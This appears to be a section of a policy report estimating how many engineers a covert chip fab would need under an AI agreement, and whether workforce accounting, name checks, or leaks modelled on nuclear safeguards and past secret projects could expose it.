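Chipmakers want to run fabs with far fewer people. Samsung aims to have unmanned fabs by 2030, partly to weaken its union after a dispute over bonuses, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). It also has a team working on robots for chip manufacturing (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung has a team working on robots for semiconductor manufacturing*). In November, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned* (Chen, 2026) reported that the three memory makers were working on shared charging standards for mobile robots in fabs, an unusual step for rivals. Unmanned fabs are still some way off, since the companies have not yet settled how to charge the robots.

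Robots would mostly replace people who carry wafers, change parts and clean machines. In the central covert fab, replacing all the wafer carriers might reduce the staff by 20. Engineers who decide what to do about a bad batch don't need to be in the cleanroom, so an "unmanned" fab could still have hundreds of them in an office next door.

AI could do more of the engineers' work, and Intel has measured results from one part of it. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) describes how Intel used a group of AI agents for eight months to look after the systems that supply its fabs with pure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. Engineers used to respond to an alarm by opening several screens, collecting the data and looking for the cause. Now the agents gather the data, find similar past cases, recommend a remedy and draft the work order, which an engineer checks and approves.

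The agents found anomalies 30 percent faster and cut technicians' workload by 15 to 20 percent, saving more than 120,000 hours of work a year. At 1,800 hours per person, that is about 67 full-time jobs. If the percentage and the hours refer to the same staff, this work originally took the equivalent of about 330 to 440 full-time technicians at Intel.

A covert fab would save much less. If it had 50 people looking after its power, water and gas, a reduction of 15 to 20 percent would save eight to ten people's work. But it might not be able to cut eight jobs, because a post staffed by one person still needs that person when there is less to do. The fab saves staff only when it can merge two posts into one. Large fabs can do this more easily, so automation would probably reduce the variable staff before the fixed staff.

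Intel's agents also worked on utilities rather than the machines that process wafers, so the result is little evidence of whether AI could take over an etching recipe or diagnose why a particular memory cell fails. Deloitte's *Semiconductor talent transformation study*, a survey of senior chip executives in the summer of 2025, found that companies across the industry were using AI to shorten cycles and improve decisions but still faced talent shortages. Companies were also building new fabs, so the shortages don't show that AI saves no labour, but they suggest it wasn't yet saving enough to end them.

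AI is improving quickly, and it is well suited to much of the work of process, integration and yield engineers, such as reading test data, comparing machine records and planning the next experiment. A small fab would have little data of its own for AI to use, but one that copied a declared fab's process could copy its records and software too. AI could reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones, but processing the wafers for each full trial would still take weeks or months, and someone would still have to repair the machines.

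If AI halved the number of process, integration and yield engineers and cut every other group by a fifth, the central staff would fall from about 450 to 300, including about 180 engineers and technicians in the first four groups. This saving is larger than Intel has measured, and there are no comparable measurements for these jobs. It is still plausible over the five or more years that a state might spend preparing and building a fab, so an estimate made in 2026 could be too high by the time the fab opened.

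## Whether a count of engineers would notice them missing

In the central estimate, a covert fab making 100,000 H100e a year employs about 300 engineers and technicians. A country able to build one might have 100,000 fab engineers in declared jobs. The missing 300 would stand out only if a count of those engineers were usually off by much less than 300. Perhaps 60 of the 300 are technicians, whom a count of engineers would leave out, so the gap would be slightly harder to notice.

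### The accounts

The formula for workforce accounting is

missing = (E + G + A − R − D − J) − F

E is the number of engineers at the last count. G is the number of graduates who have joined since then, and A is the number of arrivals from abroad or other industries. R is the number who retired or died, D is the number who moved abroad, and J is the number who changed to other kinds of work. F is the number found in declared jobs.

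Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 fab engineers. It gains 8,000 graduates and 2,000 arrivals, and loses 2,500 people to retirement, 500 to other countries and 4,000 to other careers. It should then have 103,000. If inspectors find 102,400, then 600 are missing. They may be working in a secret fab, or 4,600 people may have changed careers instead of 4,000.

With this sum, inspectors can find only people who disappear after the first count. If a state staffs its fab before the agreement begins, and the first count covers only declared jobs, inspectors never count the fab's engineers. Rapidus began hiring more than five years before its planned start of production, so a state might well begin that early. To include these engineers, inspectors would have to reconstruct the starting number from older graduation and employment records.

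Gradual hiring is easier to deal with. A fab that hires 100 engineers a year leaves a gap of only 100 in each year's accounts, but inspectors can add several years together. Each year's closing count is the next year's opening count, so the counts in between cancel out, leaving only the first count, the last count and the movements between them. If the first and last counts both overlook the same 1,000 people, that mistake cancels too. But mistakes about movements accumulate. Inspectors who underestimated career changes by 200 a year would wrongly count 600 people as missing after three years, twice the 300 the fab would have hired.

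### How large a gap would stand out

Suppose no engineers are hidden. Errors will still put the calculated gap above or below zero, typically by about the standard error, s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gap exceeds 1.645 × s 5 percent of the time, so inspectors who accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate would set the alarm at that level.

Now suppose that the state has hidden some engineers. The calculated gap will vary around their true number. For the gap to fall below the alarm level only 5 percent of the time, the true number has to be another 1.645 × s above it. So

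detection threshold = 1.645 × s + 1.645 × s ≈ 3.3 × s

This formula comes from nuclear material accounting. Lyman (2005) explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that inspectors used it to work out how much plutonium a plant could lose without their noticing. With a measurement error of 1 percent, Japan's large Rokkasho reprocessing plant could lose 246 kg a year unnoticed. The inspectors' goal was to notice a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

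A count of engineers has the same problem. With an error of 1 percent in a count of 100,000, s is 1,000 and the detection threshold is about 3,300, eleven times the covert fab's 300 people. With those 300 missing, the alarm would go off 9 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 5 percent when nobody is missing.

To reliably notice 300 missing engineers, inspectors would need the error in their count, s, to be no more than 91, or less than 0.1 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary lists the errors expected when plants measure nuclear material. They range from 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants to 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants, and reach 25 percent for stored waste. Inspectors would have to count engineers twice as accurately as an enrichment plant accounts for its uranium.

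Inspectors could accept more false alarms to reduce the chance of a miss. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the IAEA's technical advisers proposed its detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and Lyman argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms to catch more diversions. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the multiplier would fall from 3.3 to 2.5 and the threshold from 3,300 to 2,500. An innocent state would then face a false alarm about once every five years, and inspectors would still be unlikely to notice 300 people missing.

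A chance of discovery much lower than 95 percent might deter a state, but more than 1,600 engineers would have to be missing for a count to have a 50 percent chance of detecting their absence.

### Why the errors don't average out

The result is very different if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one engineer makes a mistake about another no more likely. Suppose the records overlook each engineer in a declared job with a probability of 2 percent, because of a misspelled name or a late form. Inspectors would expect to lose 2,000 of the 100,000 this way and could allow for it. Only the random variation around 2,000 would remain:

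s = √(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44

The threshold is then about 150, so 300 missing engineers would almost certainly set off the alarm. This threshold is more than twenty times lower than in the earlier example, even though there are twice as many individual mistakes, because these mistakes mostly cancel each other out.

But inspectors would have to know that the rate was 2 percent. If it was 2.3 percent, another 300 people would be missing from the records, as many as the covert fab employs. Inspectors could measure the rate by picking engineers at random in declared fabs and looking them up in the records. Checking 1,000 people would be enough for a threshold of about 1,450, but for a threshold of 300 they would have to check about 19,000.

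Differences in definition are worse, because they affect many people at once and in the same direction. An engineer who runs the gas supply at TSMC's Arizona fab works for Linde, not TSMC. A process engineer in a solar-cell factory uses some of the same machines as one in a chip fab. If the universities' figures count these people as chip engineers and the employers' figures don't, all of them appear to be missing. Asking more employers the same question would not correct this error.

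Changes in the job market also affect many people at once. DIGITIMES reports that during China's chip boom of 2021 and 2022, start-ups offered such high pay that process engineers left wafer fabs to become chip designers. Inspectors who assumed the usual number of career changes would have counted many process engineers as missing when they had only changed jobs.

Counting every year for four years would halve the errors that vary by chance from one year to the next, but it would not reduce an error of definition. So the extra counts that a slow fab allows would help inspectors much less than it seems, unless each count checks people in a new way.

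### Counting only the specialists

A shared error grows with the size of the group, so inspectors can reduce it by counting a smaller group. The engineers who matter most are those who can run an advanced process, and there are far fewer of them than fab engineers overall. In the central estimate, the covert fab has 96 process engineers and 40 integration engineers, or 136 in all. If the country has 5,000 such specialists, an error of 1 percent is only 50 people, and the threshold is about 165.

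That is close to 136, and the alarm would go off about 86 percent of the time. But the result depends heavily on the error.

| Error in a count of 5,000 | Detection threshold | Chance of noticing 136 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82 | Over 99% |
| 1% | 165 | 86% |
| 2% | 330 | 39% |
| 5% | 820 | 14% |

The 5,000 is a round number, but SMIC's figures suggest that it is about right for China. At TSMC Arizona's ratio of staff to wafers, SMIC's advanced lines would employ between 3,500 and 7,900 people, perhaps half of them engineers. The letter attributed to Liang Mong-song mentions another 2,000 or more engineers in development. That makes about 3,750 to 6,000 engineers in total, some of whom work on equipment or yield. Other companies' advanced fabs would add to this. If there were only 3,000 specialists, the threshold at a 1 percent error would be about 100, and 136 missing people would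 exceed it.

Counting specialists to within 1 percent is probably harder than counting fab engineers in general that accurately. Inspectors would have to decide whether the group includes someone who runs a 28 nm process and could learn a 7 nm one in a year. People also constantly join the group as declared fabs train them for newer processes. Misjudging a net 50 people would be enough to put the count off by 1 percent.

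The state also doesn't have to take all 136 from this group. If only a third to a half of them needed experience, as at TSMC Arizona, 45 to 68 specialists would go missing, and a count with a 1 percent error would reveal their absence 23 to 39 percent of the time. The rest of the fab's staff would come from older fabs and universities, where there are more people and a gap is harder to see. This would slow the fab's progress, since the experienced engineers would have to teach the others.

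Retirements could also hide engineers who leave for a covert fab. SEMI, a chip industry trade association, says that one-third of American chip employees are 55 or older. If a third of 5,000 specialists retired over ten years, about 170 would leave the count every year, more than the covert fab needs. China's industry has grown so fast recently that its workforce is probably younger, but inspectors would still need to confirm that people recorded as retired had stopped working.

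### What the published figures look like

China is the most useful test. It has a large chip industry, and companies and officials there have commissioned many surveys of its workers because they have worried for years about a shortage of engineers.

Counts of China's chip workforce differ by at least a few percent. *The Training, Education, and Deployment of Semiconductor/IC Talent in China* (Simon 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, puts the workforce at 541,000 "by 2021". *Tech war* (Cao 2022) cites a semi-official survey of more than 2,000 companies that found 570,700 at the end of 2021. The 5 percent difference may be real growth if Simon's figure is for the start of that year. If it is an error, the same percentage error in a count of 100,000 fab engineers would give a detection threshold of about 16,500.

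The total depends heavily on who is counted. Li reports in *JW Insights Report releases latest profile of professionals* that China's 135 listed chip companies had 456,600 employees in 2021. That is 80 percent of the semi-official total, even though Simon mentions more than 2,800 companies in chip design alone. Li's figure includes makers of equipment and electronic components, which the national survey may have left out. Only 119,200 of the listed companies' employees were technical staff, and some of those were designers. Since other companies employ engineers too, 100,000 fab engineers is a plausible order of magnitude for the country.

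Estimates of the shortage vary even more. Peking University put it at about 300,000 people in 2019 (Pan, *China's semiconductor industry faces a growing talent shortage*). The consulting company JW Insights (2021) put it at 200,000 in 2020. For 2022, a report by Arm China and a consulting firm found a gap of only 35,000 (Liang, *China's semiconductor talent supply faces structural imbalance*). Unlike headcounts, shortages are a matter of opinion, because they depend on how many people companies would like to hire. But some of the estimates imply a headcount. JW Insights estimated 720,000 jobs in 2020, so about 520,000 people must have held one. For 2023, *The latest JW Insights' Talent Report sheds light on a staggering demand* (Yuan, 2023) gives a demand of 766,500 and a gap of 200,000, which leaves 566,500 people. That would be slightly fewer than the semi-official survey found two years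 earlier, even though the industry was growing.

The number of graduates, G in the formula, is just as uncertain. Simon reports that 210,000 students graduated in chip-related subjects in 2020 and that 13.77 percent of them, or about 29,000, joined the industry. He also gives a general range of 15 to 20 percent, and at 20 percent about 13,000 more graduates would have joined. Yuan puts the number of chip graduates at fewer than 30,000 a year, about a seventh of Simon's figure, but may count only those with the right degree or those who take a job in the industry. Simon also cites a recruitment company's figure of 67,000 people hired from campuses in 2021, more than twice the 29,000 implied for the year before.

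These figures are enough for a trial run of the accounts for 2021. The trial starts with Simon's 541,000, takes hiring from the recruitment company's figures, and calculates departures from the 20.7 percent turnover rate Liang reports for that year. Engineers who move between chip companies count once as leavers and once as hires, so these moves should cancel out.

| Entry for 2021 | People |
|---|---|
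| Workforce at the start of the year | 541,000 |
| Hired from campuses | + 67,000 |
| Hired from the job market | + 236,000 |
| Left their jobs | − 112,000 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 732,000 |
| Counted at the end of the year | 570,700 |
| Missing | 161,000 |

The hiring figures probably cover a wider industry than the headcounts, or include jobs that companies planned but never filled. China was certainly not hiding 161,000 chip workers. But that gap is more than 500 times the engineering staff of the covert fab, so an inspectorate could not assemble useful accounts from published statistics, however carefully it did the arithmetic.

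The American figures are better but have similar problems. Hunt and Zwetsloot (2020), in *The Chipmakers*, put the American chip workforce at about 240,000. They note that official statistics combine chip companies with makers of other electronic components and leave out companies that design chips without making them. The government also collects detailed data on people with new doctorates but not on those with master's degrees, who make up a large share of the industry's skilled recruits.

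Hunt and Zwetsloot also found that more than half of the foreign engineers whom fabs and equipment makers sponsored for permanent residence had degrees in fields such as chemical engineering, mechanical engineering, materials science and physics. Counting graduates in microelectronics would therefore miss many process engineers and include many chip designers.

Most of these surveys were meant to help companies hire or governments plan university places, and an error of 5 percent is harmless for those purposes. None was meant to verify an agreement. An agreement could require every employer to report the same jobs in the same way on the same day, which should remove much of the difference between counts. Nobody has tried this, so any estimate of how close it would bring the error to 1 percent is a guess.

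### Following individual engineers

High turnover makes any count quickly outdated. Liang reports that turnover in China's chip industry fell to 18 percent in 2022, and that three-quarters of those who left had more than five years' experience. At that rate, about 900 of the 5,000 specialists would change jobs in a year. If inspectors lost track of 5 percent of those 900, 45 people would appear to be missing, nearly the whole allowance for a 1 percent error. Simon quotes the co-founder of a Chinese training school who described engineers tripling their salaries by moving through three companies.

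Governments have much better records of individuals than the published totals suggest. In 2024, Shenzhen's human resources bureau issued rules for recognising people who fill scarce chip jobs, based on the income tax they paid over the previous 12 months at their current employer and their education or work history. A city government can evidently connect a named engineer with an employer, a salary and a career. However, the rules cover only senior people in scarce jobs, and tax records identify an engineer's employer but not the place of work.

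Inspectors could also compare the number of employees a company declares with the total in its social insurance records, which anyone can look up. DIGITIMES used a commercial database to find that two companies belonging to Zeku, a chip designer owned by the phone maker Oppo, had enrolled more than 1,700 employees in 2021, twice as many as a year before. The totals don't show what the employees do, however, and a company can keep people out of its total by paying them through an agency.

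A count could also build on the occupational standard for integrated-circuit engineers that China's human resources and industry ministries published in 2021, which has an official code and three grades. Using one code everywhere would prevent some of the confusion in the surveys. But the code covers the whole occupation, so it would not distinguish integration engineers from chip designers. Inspectors would also have to record the type of process step and the process generation each person works on.

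No one seems to have published a measurement of how completely any of these records cover chip engineers, so there is no direct evidence for the most important number in the calculation, the error in the specialist count.

### When the state keeps the records

Everything so far assumes that the records are honest but contain mistakes. A state willing to hide a fab would probably also be willing to falsify its accounts. If it put the fab's engineers on a declared company's payroll, as Huawei's network could have done, even a perfect count would show no gap.

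Nuclear inspectors also start from a state's own accounts, which they verify with independent measurements under the standard agreement that Cochran quotes. The IAEA treats loose material, such as powder, differently from separate items, such as fuel assemblies. It expects some powder to be unaccounted for because no measurement is exact. The count of items should match the records exactly, so a single missing item needs an explanation.

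If the state has to declare specialists by name instead of giving totals, inspectors can check them individually by choosing names at random and asking to meet those people at their declared workplaces. Suppose 136 of the 5,000 declared specialists really work at the covert fab. The chance that n random checks pick none of them is (1 − 136/5,000)^n, which falls to 5 percent after about 110 checks.

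| People on the declared list | Really at the covert fab | Checks for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 specialists | 136 | 110 |
| 5,000 specialists | 68 | 220 |
| 100,000 fab engineers | 300 | 1,000 |

So a thousand random checks could detect missing engineers that a headcount could detect only if its error were below 0.1 percent. Checking names also avoids most of the trouble with definitions, because it only matters whether each person is where the state says, not whether they count as an integration engineer.

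Inspectors may select a covert engineer for a check and still not recognise them as one. If 5 percent of engineers are on holiday, ill or travelling on a given day, 110 checks will turn up five or six innocent absences, and inspectors will have to follow up each of them. A state with enough warning could bring an engineer back for the day, so inspectors would need to arrive at short notice, confirm identities, and ask what each person had been working on. They would also need to check the engineer's answers against those of colleagues and the fab's records of who changed which recipe.

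Several proposals for AI agreements already include some of this. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors interview fab employees and audit inventories, and think this would be feasible in less than a year. The inspectors would be there to confirm what a fab makes and how much, but they could also ask employees where their former colleagues had gone. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing AI researchers, ventilation technicians and hardware suppliers to find undeclared data centres or mistakes in reports about declared ones.

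Nuclear law has a precedent for giving inspectors access to people. The IAEA's statute, as Cochran quotes it, gives them access to "any person who by reason of his occupation deals with" safeguarded materials or equipment. It also lets the state being inspected send officials with the inspectors, which would discourage an engineer from speaking freely.

Random checks work only for people on the list. To find people the state has left off, inspectors need names from sources it doesn't control. Patents and research papers name engineers and often their employers. Foreign universities know their graduates, and foreign chipmakers such as Samsung and TSMC know who left them for China. ASML presumably knows which Chinese engineers it has trained. Inspectors could look for each of these people on the state's list and ask about anyone missing.

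Such sources wouldn't have to be complete. If they listed a random 2.2 percent of the country's specialists, or about 110 out of 5,000, there would be a 95 percent chance that they included at least one of the 136 at the covert fab. But with turnover at 18 percent, around 20 of those 110 would have changed jobs in the past year, so most discrepancies would have ordinary explanations.

The real chance is lower because the names would not be a random sample. Patents and papers name researchers more often than the engineers who keep a production line running, and a state would have reason to leave its best-known people where they are. Young engineers who have worked only in their own country may not appear in any foreign source. But outside sources would probably cover far more than 2.2 percent of senior engineers, whom a new fab needs most. Leaks and defectors could add names that no record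 contains.

A state might refuse to hand over such a list even if it had nothing to hide. The names of its 5,000 best process engineers would be useful to foreign recruiters and intelligence services, and the engineers might object. An agreement could reduce these risks by letting inspectors consult the list only inside that country, or see only the names they had drawn for a check. But these restrictions would make it harder to compare the list with outside sources.

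Inspectors would also have to decide what to do about a discrepancy that nobody could explain. Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant where about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator thought the missing plutonium was dust stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments were too inaccurate to prove it. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until the discrepancy became public. Cleaning up and replacing the equipment then took more than two years and cost $100 million.

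Lyman also describes a case where nuclear accounting was slow but still useful. A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked for months, releasing liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were broken, and the staff who kept the nuclear accounts were the first to notice a problem, eight months after the leak began. An eight-month delay in detecting a covert fab would be tolerable, because a fab takes years to build and staff.

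A missing engineer should be easier to explain than missing plutonium. Someone who has retired or become a teacher can meet an inspector within days, and someone who has emigrated can call from abroad. If the state repeatedly failed to produce particular people, especially several who had worked together on the same process, it could not blame measurement error as it could with plutonium.

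## Secret workforces that came to light

A covert fab's 300 engineers and technicians are too few to stand out in a national headcount, but any of them could tell someone about the fab. Three secret projects give some idea of how likely that is: a Chinese project to build an EUV lithography machine, South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, and Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. Outsiders learned of all three, but insiders clearly provided the main evidence only in the Chinese case.

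### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

Reuters revealed the Chinese project in December 2025 in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people who knew about the project told Reuters that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

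Reuters doesn't say how many people built the prototype, but the team included former ASML engineers, some of them Chinese-born and recently retired. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines while a camera over each desk records the steps. The wider effort, which Huawei helps coordinate, involves thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across China.

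One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name when he joined. Inside, he recognised former colleagues also using aliases. Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps them apart so that few people know the scope of the project.

Comparing a fab's staff list with a list of former ASML employees wouldn't identify people who used aliases. But the engineer recognized his colleagues by sight, so inspectors might be able to identify people by bringing someone who had worked with them. Getting the names from ASML could also be difficult, because European privacy laws limit how far the company can track former employees. An agreement might need to make an exception for inspectors.

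China began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, so about six years passed before the prototype became public, though there were earlier signs. Huawei recruiters had been approaching two ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, moved to a Shanghai institute and led a team that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers in March 2025. An outsider could have inferred from these signs that China was hiring ASML's people to develop EUV, but not that a machine was already running in Shenzhen. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about the machine before the public did.

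Reporting in 2026 has added little about the prototype. In July it was still years from production, as The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described it as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. That would be much later than the insiders' date of 2030, but the article was about a different project, a light source that the start-up Langdao Silex had publicly unveiled.

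Jo's experts think China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. There is no evidence that anyone leaked the Shenzhen project for that reason. But China had less to lose from the news than a state caught breaking an agreement would, so a state hiding a fab in breach of an agreement may guard it more carefully than China guarded the Shenzhen project.

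The Straits Times article also describes how the toolmaker Aishengna came to light. The company was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, but it has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that an unidentified state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. Two days later Reuters named Aishengna, relying on one anonymous source. Corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with a known lithography start-up. By then the company had existed for almost three years, and the records would have meant little to anyone who didn't already have a reason to look.

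A separate, disputed claim is that one of ASML's own EUV machines has reached China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick raised this with ASML's executives. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one. It argues that nobody could move or run a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing without ASML noticing. The US government has published no evidence for the claim.

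The claim has no bearing on whether the Shenzhen prototype exists. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) also point out in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that having a machine would teach Chinese engineers about its parts but not everything they need to build and maintain one. If the claim were true, it would show a failure to track equipment, but it would be weak evidence about how well a workforce keeps secrets.

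### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme is the closest match in size to a covert fab. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reports that it employed 1,000 people in total, but never more than 300 at once. Thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, processing and enrichment, which were not secret. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) says 250 people worked at the enrichment plant that supplied the weapons. The plant ran three shifts a day, seven days a week, as a fab would.

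Enrichment had also begun in secret, in a small warehouse in Pretoria in the 1960s, according to a history from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. As the work grew, more people and organisations learned of it, and the government decided it could no longer keep the programme's existence secret. In 1970 it announced the enrichment plant and said the purpose was commercial, while the military purpose stayed hidden for longer. This is the clearest case of a project becoming too large to hide, though the government disclosed it before anyone exposed it.

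Secret research on nuclear explosives began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973, a small team worked at a propulsion laboratory whose managers may not have known what the team was doing. The prime minister approved an underground test site in 1974, and workers finished two shafts in the Kalahari Desert by 1977.

Satellite photographs of its test site exposed South Africa's nuclear programme. Arms Control Wonk (2015) recounts that a Soviet satellite photographed the site on July 3 and 4, 1977. After a second satellite photographed it, Soviet analysts concluded that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told President Jimmy Carter in early August, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). American intelligence soon confirmed the discovery, and the Washington Post reported it by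 the end of the month.

But the Soviets may have learned about the weapons programme from a spy before they had satellite photographs. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said that he was the source. He also said the Soviets had shown the United States evidence of the programme in 1976, a year before the photographs. The spy and satellite accounts could both be right, since a tip from Gerhardt would have told the Soviets where to point their cameras.

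South Africa's nuclear weapon programme continued after exposure stopped the test. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American agencies kept watching the research centre, the enrichment plant and the test site. South Africa still completed most of its usable weapons in 1988 and 1989, according to Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, says that a serious safety defect, not foreign pressure, had delayed them. According to the preface, most analysts in the 1980s assumed the programme existed.

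South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons by the time IAEA inspectors arrived in 1991. The inspectors became suspicious because the country had declared a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, and Western intelligence agencies directed them to a building where engineers had tested a weapon's core. Leaks about the inspections reached the press, and the African National Congress pressed the government to explain. President de Klerk admitted to the programme in March 1993. He then gave the IAEA a list of the people who had worked on it and let inspectors interview them.

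### Fordow

Iran built the Fordow plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. On September 21, 2009, it told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies already knew about the site. American officials said they had been following it for several years, and thought Iran had written to the IAEA because it had discovered that they were watching.

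Iran said it decided in 2007 to build the Fordow plant. The IAEA later obtained satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Fordow stayed hidden from the public for two to seven years, depending on which start date is right, and from foreign intelligence agencies for less time.

The number of people who built and staffed Fordow does not appear to be public. The plant had not yet begun enriching uranium in 2009, so most people who knew about it were probably builders, planners, suppliers and guards. The three governments have not said how much they learned from satellites and how much from people. Fordow is good evidence that intelligence agencies can find a small underground plant before it starts operating, but weak evidence that its staff revealed it.

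The discovery is impressive because centrifuge plants are easy to disguise. The National Academies estimated in 2005 that a plant making enough uranium for ten weapons a year would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity. Many large commercial buildings use as much, and Fordow had only a third as many centrifuges.

### Does a larger staff mean earlier exposure?

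| Project | People | Time from start to public exposure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV machine | Thousands in the wider effort | About 6 years | Anonymous insiders |
| South African weapons | Up to 300 at once, 1,000 in total | About 6 years | Satellite photographs, perhaps a spy |
| Fordow | Not public | 2 to 7 years | Satellite photographs and undisclosed intelligence |

Six years is a worryingly long time for inspectors to miss a covert fab, because by then it might already have made several years' worth of chips. SMIC took about six years after Liang Mong-song arrived to make a useful 7 nm-class processor, but a state copying a finished process could be quicker.

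Three cases are too few to tell whether a larger staff leads to earlier exposure, and larger datasets aren't yet enough either. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) covers 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012. It records when each plant was built and operated, and whether the country may have built it in secret. Its description mentions neither staff numbers nor dates of discovery. Someone would have to add both to test whether plants with more employees came to light sooner.

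Alex Bollfrass measured the accuracy of Cold War intelligence on nuclear programmes. He reports in Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British estimates were right more than 90 percent of the time. Most errors were underestimates, which since the 1960s have been ten times as common as overestimates. Agencies also did worse on larger and more complex programmes, even though these presumably gave them more people to recruit and more to photograph. So a larger staff may make a fab easier to discover without making its progress easier to judge.

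Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, because inspectors in declared fabs could improve intelligence agencies' estimates even if they never counted the engineers accurately.

*Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2018) uses game theory to model a contest between one player who schedules a secret project's tasks and another who chooses which tasks to watch. The first player does best by starting each task as late as possible, because a task can't reveal the project before it begins. The second has to weigh how early a task happens against how easy it is to detect. In an example based on a nuclear weapons project, choosing carefully which tasks to watch significantly reduces the harm.

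The model covers the timing of tasks, not the number of workers, but it helps explain why engineers are worth watching. A state would like to hire them late, yet it needs many of them years before the first useful chip.

A simple calculation can bring in the number of people. Suppose each employee has the same small chance, r, of exposing the fab in any given year, and that each decides independently. With N employees over t years, the chance that at least one does so is

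chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N × t</sup>

The two cases with known or estimated staff suggest that r is very roughly one in 5,000 per person per year. South Africa's programme employed at most 300 people at a time for the 15 years from 1974 until the government cancelled it in 1989. That is at most 4,500 person-years, with one known spy. Reuters had three sources on the Shenzhen project. If "thousands of engineers" means 3,000 people over six years, that is one source for every 6,000 person-years.

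| Staff over five years | r = 1 in 2,000 | r = 1 in 5,000 | r = 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (low estimate for the fab) | 42% | 20% | 5% |
| 450 (central estimate) | 68% | 36% | 11% |
| 1,000 (high estimate) | 92% | 63% | 22% |
| 2,450 (central fab and a secret supply chain) | Over 99% | 91% | 46% |

At one in 5,000, the central fab would have about a one in three chance of exposure within five years. Hiding the whole supply chain as well would raise that chance to nine in ten. So even if nobody could count the engineers, a state would have a strong reason to keep the staff small.

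The middle column is weak evidence, though. Gerhardt was a naval officer, not an employee of the programme, and Reuters' sources may not have worked in the laboratory. The 3,000 is a guess. Employees also don't decide independently whether to talk, since a political crisis or a brutal manager could push many of them to do so at once. The rate probably also depends on what happens to those who talk. The National Academies propose that states make it illegal to take part in a violation, require people to report one to an international body, and guarantee immunity to those who do. These measures should raise the rate, but a state that wanted to cheat would screen its staff for loyalty, which would lower it.

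A leak is also useful only if someone can follow it up. American officials would not produce evidence for their accusation about ASML's machine, so it has made no public progress. Under an agreement that allowed challenge inspections, an inspectorate could follow up a credible tip by visiting the site.

All of this evidence has a more serious bias, because programmes that nobody ever discovered are missing from the record. If ten secret fabs each had a 10 percent chance of exposure every year, about four would be public after five years, and those four would have stayed hidden for an average of less than three years. The true average for all ten would be ten years, but nobody would know about the other six. The same bias suggests that one in 5,000 is too high, because it comes only from exposed projects. South Africa is a partial exception, since its government disclosed much that outsiders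 had not found.

### How a chip fab differs

A fab would be harder to keep secret than a bomb programme in several ways. South Africa needed only a handful of weapons and could then have stored them with very few people. The National Academies conclude that informants are much more useful for finding secret production than secret stocks, because production involves many more people. A covert fab has to keep producing for years if its chips are to matter, and as staff leave and are replaced, more people know about it. South Africa's programme employed more than three times as many people over its life as it did at its peak. At that ratio, a fab with 450 staff would eventually have about 1,500 current and former employees. The calculation above doesn't count anyone who has left.

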